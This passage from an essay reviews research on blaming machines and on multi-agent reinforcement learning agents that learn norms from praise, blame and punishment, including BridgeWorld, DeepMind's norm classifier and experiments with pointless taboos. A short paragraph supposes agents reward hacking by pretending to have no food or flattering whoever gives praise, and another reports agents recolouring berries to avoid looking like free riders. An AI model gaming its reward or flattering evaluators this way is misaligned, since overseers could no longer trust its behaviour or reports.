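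Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution made by far the largest difference. People judged the action about equally wrong whoever did it. They were as willing to say the robot knew about the pollution as to say the man did, even when they could choose a more cautious wording, such as that it "had information". But they blamed the robot less than the man or the company when people fell ill. They also blamed the robot less when its action caused illness than when the rain prevented the illness, which is the reverse of how people usually treat one another.

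Stuart and Kneer suggest that when someone has been hurt, people look past the robot for a human who is really responsible. That would fit the idea that blame is a demand for an answer, since a human can give one. But the reversal needs confirming, because it comes from a single story and was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't.

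Some people want to go further and punish the machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the few studies of this wish. In work by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. Yet most would not grant the systems property or independence, which leaves little to take away. They thought punishment could reform the systems, but doubted that it would deter them or give them what they deserved. In an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, people who discovered that a computer had cheated them in dividing a sum of money gave up some of their own share to reduce the computer's, though they acknowledged afterwards that money means nothing to a computer.

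Ungless and colleagues quote the ethicist Trystan Goetze, who describes blaming something that can't be responsible as "merely shouting into the void". They answer that victims' wishes matter even if they rest on a mistake, because people may go on feeling wronged when the law punishes the developer but not the machine. They call this a satisfaction gap, and want researchers to find out what would close it. If Fricker is right about what injured people should hope for, deleting the system might not close the gap, since deletion wouldn't give them anyone who understands what happened to them.

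Designers could also use people's reproaches to train a machine, whether or not it understands them. Stuart and Kneer warn that if people really do blame robots less when the harm is worse, a robot that learned from their blame could come to prefer actions with a greater risk of hurting someone.

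## Artificial agents rewarded by praise and penalised by blame

One way to train a machine on people's reactions is to treat praise as a reward and blame as a penalty. Jakob Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, built software agents that learn this way in a simulated world where they die if nobody shares food or rescues anyone. The agents are tiny by 2026 standards. Each agent's character consists of three numbers, so we can trace exactly how praise changes it.

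### From Strawson to a reward

Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, wanted to build a virtuous machine. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, is concerned mainly with a person's character and less with rules or the results of single acts. An earlier design paper, *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021), proposes a software equivalent for each of Aristotle's main ideas. A virtue becomes a number that determines how the agent acts in a given situation. Practical wisdom, which people gain from experience, becomes a learning process. Flourishing, the goal that the virtues serve, becomes the reward. Stenseke deliberately left open what the reward should measure, since a machine that drives a car and one that looks after old people may need different goals. One example he gave of such a goal was to receive more praise and less blame from others.

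The 2022 paper justifies this choice in a single sentence. There Stenseke points out that people use reactive attitudes and social sanctions to hold one another responsible, condemn free riders and enforce norms of cooperation, and he cites Strawson's lecture and a review by the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

1. People hold one another responsible through reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude.
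2. Groups keep cooperation going by sanctioning free riders.
3. An artificial agent that is to take part in moral life should therefore change its conduct in response to such attitudes and sanctions.
4. A reinforcement learning agent changes its conduct in response to reward.
5. A designer should therefore make the agent's reward rise when others praise it and fall when they blame it.

Only the first two steps come from the works that Stenseke cites. The second has good support, since Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Social norms and human cooperation*, conclude from a range of experiments that sanctions are decisive for enforcing norms. But the people in those experiments sanctioned one another by taking money. Stenseke's agents only express approval and disapproval, so he also has to assume that these can have the same effect as a fine.

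Strawson supports the first step, but he would have objected to the move from the third step to the fifth. His complaint against the optimist applies here too, since a lower reward after a selfish act influences conduct without expressing any attitude. His work therefore supports the claim that reactive attitudes are important in human life, but not the idea that a number can stand in for them.

### BridgeWorld

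In Stenseke's simulated world, BridgeWorld, a hundred agents live on a central island connected by bridges to four others. Only one of the four has food at any time, and the food moves every fourth day. Each day an agent crosses to one of the outer islands, collects 1.25 units of food if it has picked the right one, returns home and eats 1 unit. It starts with 5 units in reserve, can store up to 10, and dies if it has less than 1 when it is time to eat. It has a one in ten chance of falling into the water on the way out, but the way back is safe.

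An agent searching alone tries islands at random until it finds the food, then returns there each day until the food moves. Over four days it collects about 2.4 units on average but eats 4. If all the agents asked one another for directions and told the truth, they would each collect about 3.4 units on average, which is much better but still too little to survive on indefinitely.

Agents can make three kinds of request, and another agent decides how to respond. Here, words such as "ask" and "lie" are names for moves in a program.

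| Request | Helpful response | Unhelpful response | Cost of helping | Trait that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the food? | Tell the truth | Lie | None | Honesty |
| Save me from drowning | Attempt a rescue | Ignore the call | Risk of drowning | Courage |
| Give me some food | Give 1.25 units | Refuse | 1.25 units | Generosity |

A contribution in the public goods game benefits everyone in the group at once, whereas help in BridgeWorld benefits only the agent that asked for it. The helper may need help from someone else another day. Refusals add up until everyone is worse off, which is why Stenseke describes the situation as a tragedy of the commons.

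Rescues need some arithmetic. For each fall, the program picks a stream level at random between −1 and +1, and the chance that a rescue succeeds is

(1 − stream level) ÷ 2.

A rescue attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success in calm water, at a stream level of −0.8, and a 10 per cent chance in a torrent, at +0.8. If an agent ignores the call, only the caller drowns. If it attempts a rescue, either both agents survive or both drown. Attempts therefore save lives on average only when the stream level is below 0.

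### Three traits and a learning rule

Each agent has a value between −1 and +1 for courage, generosity and honesty. Stenseke bases the scale on Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two faults. Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceitfulness to truthfulness. He admits that the honesty scale is unusual, since Aristotle placed truthfulness between boasting and understatement.

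A threshold function turns each trait into an act:

*f*(*x*) = 1 if *w* × *x* ≥ *ψ*, and otherwise 0.

Here *x* is the situation, *w* is the weight that the trait gives it, *ψ* is the threshold, and 1 and 0 are the two possible responses. In BridgeWorld, this means that an agent gives food if its generosity is above 0. If it knows where the food is, it tells the truth when its honesty is above 0. It attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the stream level.

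The agent learns each time it responds to a request. The relevant trait moves 0.1 further in the direction it already leans if the response raised the agent's reward, and 0.1 the other way if the response lowered it. For praise/blame agents, the reward depends on the other agents, which praise them for truthful answers, rescues and gifts, and blame them for lies, ignored calls and refusals.

### One reproach and what follows it

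Suppose an agent has a generosity of −0.05 when another agent begs it for food. It refuses because its generosity is below 0. The beggar blames it, and its reward falls. Because the trait leans towards selfishness, the rule moves it 0.1 towards generosity, to +0.05, so the agent gives food to the next beggar. An agent that started at −0.85 would have to be blamed nine times before it gave.

The second beggar praises the gift, and the agent's generosity rises to +0.15. Each further gift earns praise and adds another 0.1, so ten gifts take the agent from +0.05 to the top of the scale. No one blames an agent for giving, so nothing lowers the trait.

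Even with a generosity of +0.05, the agent gives to everyone who begs, however little it has. If it has 2 units left, a gift leaves it with 0.75, and it starves at its next meal. More praise makes things worse, because an agent with a generosity of 0.5 or more no longer asks where the food is, which can leave it nearly a unit of food worse off every four days. Stenseke also writes that selfless agents are slower to beg than equally hungry selfish ones. His printed formula makes them quicker to beg, because it multiplies hunger by a number that rises with generosity, so either the formula or the description must contain a mistake.

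A higher courage value changes which rescues an agent attempts. An agent at 0 attempts only rescues that are more likely to succeed than to fail, while an agent at +0.9 will jump in when its chance of success is barely 5 per cent. If stream levels are spread evenly over the scale, a group whose members all have a courage of +1 loses one life per fall on average, the same as a group in which nobody attempts a rescue. A group at 0 loses three-quarters of a life per fall.

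As Stenseke states the learning rule, blaming an agent for refusing a rescue can make it less brave. Suppose an agent with a courage of +0.3 ignores a drowning companion because the stream level is +0.5. Blame ought to raise its courage, but because its courage is positive, the rule lowers it to +0.2. The stream level is also an input to the learning function, and the program may use it to correct for this. Even if it doesn't, courage rises on average. Agents with positive courage attempt more rescues than they refuse, and praise raises their courage each time. Blame raises the courage of agents with negative courage, which refuse more rescues than they attempt. The danger of a rescue never lowers the reward, because agents that drown don't learn from the attempt.

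### How many agents died

Stenseke compared praise/blame agents with three other kinds. Selfish agents gain reward by ignoring calls for help and refusing food, and lose it by helping. Selfish/selfless agents combine both kinds of aim. The third kind does not learn. Each run had 100 agents of one kind and lasted 1,000 cycles, or days. He repeated each condition ten times.

Agents start with random traits, which can change over the generations even without learning. When an agent dies, the program replaces it with a new one whose traits are the average of those of two randomly chosen agents or, five per cent of the time, random. Agents that live longer have more chances to pass on their traits, including any changes they have learned. The group without learning shows the effect of this process alone.

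Stenseke also ran versions in which agents could copy a moral exemplar. Each agent met another at random and copied its traits if that agent had accumulated more reward.

| Kind of agent | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Mean with copying | Standard deviation with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish/selfless mix | 1.843 | 0.033 | 1.803 | 0.026 |
| Praise/blame | 2.218 | 0.042 | 2.286 | 0.075 |
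| No learning | 2.452 | 0.508 | (not run) | (not run) |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 | 4.076 | 0.913 |

In his graphs, Stenseke divides the average number of deaths per day by 5. The figures in the table appear to use the same scale, since about ten agents fall into the water each day and seven or eight of them would die even under the best rescue policy. If so, about 11 praise/blame agents died each day, compared with about 15 selfish agents, 12 that did not learn and 9 of the mixed type.

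Praise and blame clearly did better than selfishness. They may also have done better than no learning, but the difference of 0.234 is less than half the standard deviation of the group without learning, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size in only ten runs. The standard deviation of the praise/blame groups was about a twelfth as large. They got nearly the same middling result every time, while groups without learning sometimes did considerably better or worse.

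Stenseke had not expected praise and blame to have so little effect. He explains that they encourage reckless rescues and selfless giving in a harsh environment. Among agents that don't learn, the most self-sacrificing tend to die before they can pass on their traits. In his plotted run without learning, average courage fell to −0.45 and average generosity to −0.28 by the end.

The rescue figures support this explanation. If praise raised courage to its maximum, about ten agents would drown each day, as many as in a group that never attempted a rescue. In that case, the praise/blame group's advantage over the selfish group must have come from sharing food. The mixed type had the same traits and learning rule but lost about two fewer agents a day, so the main weakness of the praise/blame agents was their reward.

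Copying helped the mixed type slightly and hurt the other two types. Stenseke reports that copying made the traits of praise/blame agents fluctuate more. When the members of a group copy those who are praised most, they also copy their willingness to die for others.

### Free riders who don't mind blame

Stenseke points out that freeloaders would exploit selfless agents in a mixed population, and says a successful group needs some way to suppress exploiters. He uses praise and blame partly because they let agents condemn freeloaders. But he never mixed the types of agent, so no praise/blame group faced a committed free rider. Some agents in the praise/blame groups started out refusing to share, but all of them responded to blame.

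A selfish agent in such a group would keep refusing to give food, because each refusal would raise its reward even though the others blamed it. It could still beg from generous agents and call on brave ones for help. They could not shut it out, because they deal with whoever asks and do not remember who refused them. The experiment shows that blame can change agents whose designer has made them sensitive to it, which is much easier than restraining agents that don't care about blame.

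Agents in BridgeWorld also blame automatically and lose nothing by doing so, so second-order free riding can't arise. Fehr and Fischbacher note that people who punish others can face retaliation, damaged relationships, lost time and emotional tension, and that people punish less when they lose more by it. A praise/blame agent that had to give up some of its food each time it blamed another might do better to leave the blaming to others.

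The agents don't work out what deserves blame, because the programmer has already decided that gifts earn praise and refusals earn blame. If he had reversed the two, the agents would have learned to refuse each other just as readily. They also can't earn praise dishonestly, because the program always registers correctly whether an agent gave or refused. Stenseke mentions reward hacking, in which learning agents sometimes increase their reward in ways their designers never intended. An agent in a more complex world might learn to get praise by pretending to have no food, or by flattering whoever gave out the praise.

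### How the reward differs from Strawson's blame

Strawson observed that when someone treads on our hand, we resent the contempt behind the act, whereas BridgeWorld agents respond to the act itself. This makes no difference to sharing food in the experiment, because an agent refuses only when its generosity is too low, which is a fair stand-in for disregard. But suppose that gifts sometimes fell into the water on the way, and that beggars who received nothing blamed the giver. A giver with a generosity of +0.15 would drop to +0.05 after one accident and to −0.05 after another. It would then start refusing people, because being blamed for accidents had taught it to be selfish.

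The rules also make no allowance for excuses. An agent with 2 units of food that refuses a beggar receives the same blame as one with 9, although the first would have died if it had given. The recklessness Stenseke reports suggests that the danger of the stream did not excuse agents either. People do make such allowances, even when they have to pay to punish. In their review, Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment in which 24 onlookers could spend money to penalise players who failed to cooperate. About 46 per cent punished such a player when the partner had cooperated, but only 21 per cent did so when the partner had also failed to cooperate. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that people treat others' failure to cooperate as a legitimate excuse for their own.

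BridgeWorld also lacks exemptions, which, as Hieronymi notes, apply whatever the quality of a person's will. An agent that the program has just created with random traits is as open to blame as one that has lived there for weeks. From outside the simulation, all the agents seem exempt. In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) considers why it seems absurd to blame a self-driving car for hitting a pedestrian. One possible explanation, he writes, is that the car can't recognise people's emotional reactions in the appropriate way. His own praise/blame agents register blame only as a change in a number.

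Uptake would require the agent to recognise that it had done wrong. A BridgeWorld agent can't apologise or dispute the charge, and it has no idea what the beggar lost. In one way, though, it is more like a person who is sorry than one who only fears a fine. If praise and blame stopped, an agent with a generosity of +0.6 would go on giving, because its traits change only when its reward does. Blame has left it with something like a habit, but this doesn't require understanding. A well-trained dog can also keep its habits after training ends without understanding the reasons for them.

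### A model of what blame does

Stenseke could reply that he never set out to reproduce resentment. In the 2021 paper, he says that he aims to build agents that can serve useful roles in human practices, and that trying to make artificial humans would be unrealistic and ethically risky. A reward can serve some of the functions that preferences serve in people, without the possibility of suffering. In the thesis, he defends the design in the same way, as a flexible blueprint that borrows from human morality. On this view, a model of blame only has to reproduce blame's effect on conduct, just as an economist can model a bank run without making the computer feel fear.

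Builders of artificial agents can also appeal to the consequentialist reading of Strawson that McGeer defends. If reactive attitudes ultimately serve to regulate behaviour, a machine that regulates its behaviour in response to praise and blame fulfils that purpose. But the reward leaves out how these attitudes regulate behaviour on McGeer's account, which is by treating people as able to understand a complaint.

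The reply answers the objection that the agents feel nothing. A delivery robot need not feel guilty if all that matters is whether it stops blocking the pavement when people complain. The reply deals less well with excuses, because they also affect conduct. A group that accepted "I have only 2 units left" as an excuse would blame only agents that had enough to give, and its members might learn to share what they could spare. They would also need a more complex trait than Stenseke gave them, because generosity in BridgeWorld does not depend on the giver's own reserve. With both changes, the group might avoid some of the needless deaths that he reports. Builders who care only about results therefore have a practical reason to consider Strawson's account of excuses.

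Exemptions could matter for similar reasons once blaming takes effort. A group that kept reproaching a selfish agent would waste its effort, and would do better to notice that this agent doesn't respond and deal with it another way. Ill will and remorse are harder to add, because BridgeWorld agents have no attitudes apart from the dispositions that produce their acts. A builder might still need something like them in a world where agents could hide a bad disposition behind good behaviour.

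### Work since 2022

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi studied learning agents whose designers had defined moral rewards for them in advance. Like Stenseke, they prefer to let moral behaviour develop through learning, because they think imposing constraints based on a single type of morality is difficult and risky. Agents with their own moral rewards don't need anyone to praise them, which avoids the problem of who will do the blaming. But their designers have to decide beforehand what counts as good conduct, as Stenseke did when he decided what the agents in BridgeWorld would praise.

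Stenseke has become more interested in the relationships within which people hold one another responsible. His 2025 thesis discusses training language models on human feedback, and he guesses that most people would find something missing even in a machine that had learned human preferences perfectly this way. He argues that being a moral agent depends half on capacities such as rationality and consciousness, and half on how people treat one another over time. He thinks humans and machines do not yet interact stably and regularly enough to form the kind of expectations people have of each other. He also suggests that machines could form new kinds of relationships rather than copy human ones.

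BridgeWorld leaves the programmer to decide whom to punish, but other researchers have built agents that learn this for themselves.

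## Artificial agents that learn what their group condemns

Stenseke's program for BridgeWorld contained a fixed list of acts that earn blame. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that start without such a list and learn whom to punish by watching whom other agents punish. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, call this design the Classifier Norm Model.

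They give the example of self-driving cars from rival companies, which have to share the road with one another and with human drivers. The companies may not want to reveal their cars' goals, and human drivers can't publish theirs, but everyone can hear a horn. A car that learned from honking which manoeuvres other drivers object to could pick up local customs that nobody had written down. People could also correct the car the way they correct each other.

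### Learning from other agents' punishments

The agents live in small simulated worlds, where each can fire a short-range beam at another, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a zap. Whenever one agent has another within range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval, so the only praise an agent gets is that others leave it alone. Every agent receives the whole record, including events that happened out of its sight, much as people hear about such events through gossip.

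Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier takes the image from just before an agent decided whether to fire and estimates the probability of a zap, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error score, which is highest for confident mistakes. For a predicted probability of 0.9, the score is about 0.1 if the zap came and 2.3 if it didn't.

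Agents hold fire far more often than they zap, so a classifier could be right nearly all the time by never predicting a zap. To prevent this, the training gives all the zaps the same total weight as all the decisions to hold fire. Suppose that agents meet grey and blue agents equally often, and zap 3 per cent of the grey ones and 1 per cent of the blue ones. With equal weights, a well-trained classifier scores a grey agent at about 0.6 and a blue one at about 0.33. It therefore classes grey agents as disapproved, although 97 per cent of them went unpunished. The weighting can thus turn a slight difference in how agents treat each other into a clear rule.

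### A bonus for punishing with the group

A prediction gives an agent no reason to fire, so Vinitsky and colleagues add a term, Ω, to its reward:

Ω = +*α* if the agent zaps and Ψ ≥ 0.5

Ω = −*β* if the agent zaps and Ψ < 0.5

Ω = 0 if the agent doesn't zap

Ψ is the number the classifier gives to the scene in front of the agent. The agent receives a bonus of *α* for zapping someone the group would probably punish and a penalty of *β* for zapping anyone else. In the main experiments *β* was twice *α*, with *α* set to 0.2 in a game about planting berries and 1 in a game about cleaning up pollution.

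The bonus removes much of the problem of second-order free riding, because an agent that gives up a turn of eating to zap a free rider now gains something from the zap. But Vinitsky and colleagues get this result by assuming that people and agents are motivated to punish what their group punishes. Their experiments can show what happens in a group with this motive, but not where the motive comes from.

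The formula does not penalise an agent for its *own* offences, so the agent learns to comply only because others may zap it if it doesn't. In Strawson's terms, the agent has a counterpart to indignation but none to guilt, a combination he doubted was possible in human beings.

### Berries and pollution

A first zap freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second zap while the mark is still there removes the target from the game for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. The mark fades after 50 steps without a zap.

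In the berry game, 16 agents share 384 patches that each grow red, green or blue berries. Agents can replant a patch in another colour. Berries grow faster when more patches share their colour, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other.

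The table shows what each type of agent would earn if the agents shared the harvest equally and ate whatever they found. The earnings cover the time an even mix takes to grow one berry per agent.

| Field | Berries per agent | Points for an agent that prefers red | Points for an agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All red | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 3 | 6 |
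| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agents have to settle on a colour, which Vinitsky and colleagues call the start-up problem. They also face a free-rider problem, because each agent does better if it eats while others do the planting. The clean-up game combines the same two problems. Agents get 1 point for each apple they eat, but apples grow well only if agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution much more than the other. Cleaning both equally has no more effect than not cleaning at all.

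In both games, an agent's colour depends on the work it last did. An agent that plants red berries turns red, and one that eats without working tends to turn grey, so the classifier can identify a likely free rider from a single image. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate on its face, who has obviously stolen a cookie even if nobody saw it happen.

This sign can mislead, because once a field is all one colour and there is nothing left to plant, even agents that have done their share turn grey when they eat. Vinitsky and colleagues noticed that agents learned to recolour berries rapidly, which kept others from mistaking them for free riders, and prevented this by making eating less likely to turn an agent grey as the field came closer to a single colour. People in the same position could have said that there was nothing left to plant, and others could have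 accepted the excuse. The agents could not make excuses, so they did pointless work where others could see the results.

### How the groups did

Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups that used the classifier to groups of ordinary learning agents, which could also zap but got no bonus for agreeing with the group. They ran the berry game with 20 different random starts and the clean-up game with 10.

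With the classifier, the leading colour covered more than half of the berry field on average, and the agents earned more points. In the clean-up game, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution and their total earnings rose substantially. These earnings include the points agents lost when punished but exclude the bonus for zapping, so the rise does not come from that bonus.

Groups with the classifier fired about as often as ordinary groups in the berry game and more often in the clean-up game, so their gains must have come from a change in whom they fired at. Ordinary agents also zap each other, for example to get a rival away from a berry. In groups with the classifier, an agent could lower its risk of being zapped by switching from free riding to planting the leading colour. Punishment didn't become rarer as more agents complied, perhaps partly because agents can earn the bonus only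 by firing.

The bonus also didn't end selfish zaps. In the berry game, an agent that zaps a well-behaved rival receives a penalty of 0.4, but still gains overall if the zap wins it even one berry. In the clean-up game, the penalty is 2, which is more than the value of an apple. When Vinitsky and colleagues set both the bonus and the penalty in that game to 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple, the agents earned a little less than before but still more than ordinary agents.

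### Why some groups chose blue

Some groups filled the field with blue berries, which no agent preferred. Early in training the agents act more or less at random, and in some runs they happen to plant a little more blue than red or green and to punish free riders. The classifiers learn this pattern. Agents then earn a bonus for zapping others that don't fit it, so they do it more often, which gives the classifiers a clearer pattern to learn. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, and it happens without any agent comparing blue with red.

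Once a group has settled on blue, each agent has reason to keep planting it. A single agent that plants red hardly changes the harvest, but the agent turns red and attracts zaps. Even if all the agents could discuss a change, those that prefer green would gain nothing from moving to red, since they get 1 point for a blue or a red berry. The same is true of a move to green for those that prefer red. The field would also be mixed during the change, and a mixed field produces fewer berries than a blue one.

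The norm is still useful. In the table, every agent earns more than twice as much from an all-blue field as from an even mix, though a red or green field would be better for half the agents and no worse for the rest. An outsider can see that blue is a poor choice because the program assigns points to every berry. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some other game their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modeling human societies, which have many such norms.

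### When the classifier keeps learning

In the main experiments, each classifier stopped learning after 100 million steps in the berry game and 50 million in the clean-up game. After that, agents could still change their behaviour, but not what they classified as an offence. To find out whether this mattered, Vinitsky and colleagues ran the clean-up game ten more times and let the classifiers keep learning. The group's earnings rose sharply early in training and then fell quickly.

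They offer two possible explanations. The first is that learning agents sometimes try actions at random, so even a cooperative agent occasionally gets zapped. Once nearly everyone cooperates, most of these random zaps hit cooperators, and the classifiers may learn that the group punishes cooperation. The second is that once free riding disappears, the classifiers see no more examples of the group punishing it, so they may forget the rule against it and allow free riding to return.

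On either explanation, the norm worked so well that agents lost the evidence they needed to maintain it. People can avoid this by telling stories about past offenders or stating the rule in words. The agents could do neither, so the designers had to choose when to fix the group's idea of an offence in place.

In another ten runs of the clean-up game, each agent learned only from zaps it had seen itself. These groups earned more than groups of ordinary agents but less than groups that shared all their information. Agents that see only nearby zaps have fewer examples to learn from, so they may form a less accurate idea of what the group punishes.

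### A taboo on a harmless berry

The blue berries were an accident, but two of the same researchers, Raphael Köster and Joel Leibo, had already worked with others on an experiment that deliberately gave agents a pointless rule. The programmers decided which acts were offences, and the agents had to learn to punish and avoid them. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) is the final version of this work, first released in 2020.

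In a study by Köster and colleagues, artificial agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, by which time an agent might have eaten several other kinds, so it was hard for the agent to learn which one had harmed it. Researchers call this a credit-assignment problem. When eating the poisonous berry was taboo, other agents punished whoever ate it. The punishment was much easier to connect with the berry than the illness was, and agents learned to avoid the poison better with the taboo than without it.

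They then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Agents with both taboos learned to punish violations and to comply faster and more reliably than agents with only the useful one. These agents also earned more overall, even though the second taboo meant they either missed out on good food or were punished for eating it. The benefit appeared in the middle stages of training.

Köster and colleagues explain that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and obey norms in general. To enforce a taboo, an agent must first learn skills such as how to recognise an offender and when to punish, and a second taboo produces more offenders to practise on. This would also explain when the pointless taboo helps, since agents at the very start can't yet enforce any rule and well-trained agents need no more practice. If so, a group would do best to adopt the pointless taboo early and drop it later.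 But agents that know the two taboos only from punishment can't tell which one to drop.

### Arrows, feathers and information

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, gave a different reason why pointless rules might help. They call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as when a driver obeys a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't. They stress that a silly rule can matter greatly to the people who follow it.

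The main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. A robot that learned to make good arrows but skipped the useless steps would break the same rules.

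Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their idea on simulated groups of 100 agents. Some agents are punishers, who always punish a violation they witness, and the others never do. In each interaction, the program pairs two agents, making one a bystander and the other the potential victim of an outsider who may break a rule. The outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys it and loses 1 point if the outsider breaks it. When the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change either way. Agents can leave the group permanently at any time and get 0 points from then on.

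If 60 per cent of the group are punishers, a victim gains 0.2 points on average when the rule is important, so staying is worthwhile. If fewer than half are punishers, agents do better by leaving. They have to estimate the proportion from the bystanders they meet.

Silly rules help an agent that is unsure how many members of its group punish violations, because they let it observe many more bystanders without risking anything as a victim. An agent with long experience of its group may have the equivalent of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers in its memory, so it estimates that 60 per cent of the group punish. One more non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 59 per cent. After an upheaval, such as the arrival of many newcomers, the agent may still estimate 60 per cent but with much less confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by shrinking the memory to 1.2 punishers and 0.8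 non-punishers. A single non-punisher then lowers the estimate to 40 per cent, and the agent may leave a sound group.

The researchers simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. After an upheaval that left 60 per cent of members as punishers, about three-quarters of the groups with nine silly interactions for every important one survived for 250 rounds, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When the proportion of punishers had really fallen to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as another benefit of silly rules, since the members were better off leaving.

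These benefits depend on punishers losing very little by enforcing silly rules. Punishers in the model give up a few points in every interaction to show that they are punishers. If they lose 0.02 points each time, and there are nine silly interactions for every important one, a punisher loses 0.2 points per important interaction. It gains only about 0.1 in return, because it is the victim in only half of the important interactions. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules quickly collapsed at this rate of loss even without an upheaval, while groups with few kept their members.

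The model also assumes that whoever punishes violations of silly rules will punish violations of important ones, which is doubtful among people. A neighbour who complains about an untidy hedge may look away when someone hits a child, and then the complaint doesn't show how safe the street is. The model also leaves out harm to the people who break the rules, because it treats them as outside the group. But the Awá man with the bright feathers belongs to his village, and everyone else gains information from the isolation that harms him.

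Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that AI systems need to distinguish silly rules from important ones, so that they can give up the silly ones first when they can't follow them all. They also wonder whether large numbers of machines ignoring silly rules would make it harder for people to judge how well their group still enforces its norms. A classifier like the one Vinitsky and colleagues later built couldn't tell silly rules from important ones, because it learns only how likely the group is to punish an act.

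### Norms as patterns of approval and disapproval

Several of the people behind the berry experiments went on to develop a general theory of norms. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, ask how people know what is appropriate in different situations, and how machines might know it too. They count gossip as a sanction even if it never reaches the person it is about, and they define a norm in two steps:

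1. A convention is a pattern that people repeat mainly because others have done so before. People decorate for Christmas in red and green for this reason, and other colours would have done as well.
2. A behaviour is normative when a convention of sanctioning, shared among people who may be strangers, encourages the behaviour or discourages the alternative.

On this definition, a norm requires conventional sanctioning, but the behaviour itself need not be conventional. Other people's praise makes skilful woodwork normative, even though a carpenter cuts a good joint because it holds. A rule that only one family has, such as washing hands on coming home, isn't a norm because strangers don't enforce it.

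People also differ from the berry agents in how they learn to comply. Berry agents use the public record to learn whom to zap, but change their own conduct only through the rewards they receive themselves. Leibo and colleagues think that people can learn to behave simply by hearing about what happened to someone else. They express this as

*p*(*a* | *o*, *m*′) < *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*).

Here *p* is the probability that a person does *a* in situation *o*, given what they remember. The two memories *m* and *m*′ are the same, except that in *m*′ someone met with disapproval for doing *a*. Under the formula, remembering that disapproval makes the person less likely to do *a*. For example, someone who hears neighbours complain about a stranger's litter may take more care not to litter, even though nobody has ever complained about their own.

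A sanction has this effect only if people recognise it as one, and whether they do also depends on convention. Leibo and colleagues retell a story about the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit family in northern Canada. Her hosts disapproved of public displays of emotion and repeatedly warned her about hers. She missed the warnings, and they had to use stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood.

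Much of this resembles Strawson's view, since he also thought that people share the demands they make on one another. But the definition does not involve ill will. Under it, a town where everyone frowned at litterers out of habit, without indignation, would still have a norm against litter. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that anger and outrage lead people to sanction others in some cases, and suggest that people may also do it to show which group they belong to.

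### What people enforce and what is right

One objection is that the theory describes what people enforce, and people have enforced terrible norms. In a society that rewards slaveholders and punishes anyone who helps a slave escape, the definition makes helping a slave escape inappropriate. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape because his society condemns it. A machine that learned only what was appropriate in that society would learn to return escaped slaves.

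Leibo and colleagues agree that history contains many such cases, and give slavery as an example. They write that there is "no neat mapping of 'appropriate' to 'morally good'". They also cite research showing that women do more than their share of tedious but necessary work, such as office administration, partly because others ask them more often and expect them to agree. They say their theory doesn't need to take a position on whether some moral truths hold in every culture.

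This answers the charge that Leibo and colleagues confuse the two ideas, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know which norms to resist. Their account of moral language makes this harder to explain. They say that people who call something moral assert that their community approves of it, and so encourage others to do it. On this account, an abolitionist in a slaveholding town who calls slavery immoral is saying something false about the town. Leibo and colleagues can explain how her words may still work as a sanction, and how the norm will change if enough people join her. But she means that slavery was wrong before anyone joined her, and their account can't explain how that could be true.

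Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They think societies hold together because people have ways of managing conflict, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. They say this "doesn't imply 'anything goes'", because people who want to live with others who disagree can defend fair procedures and condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. But they see these principles as belonging to particular political systems, such as liberal democracy, rather than as timeless truths.

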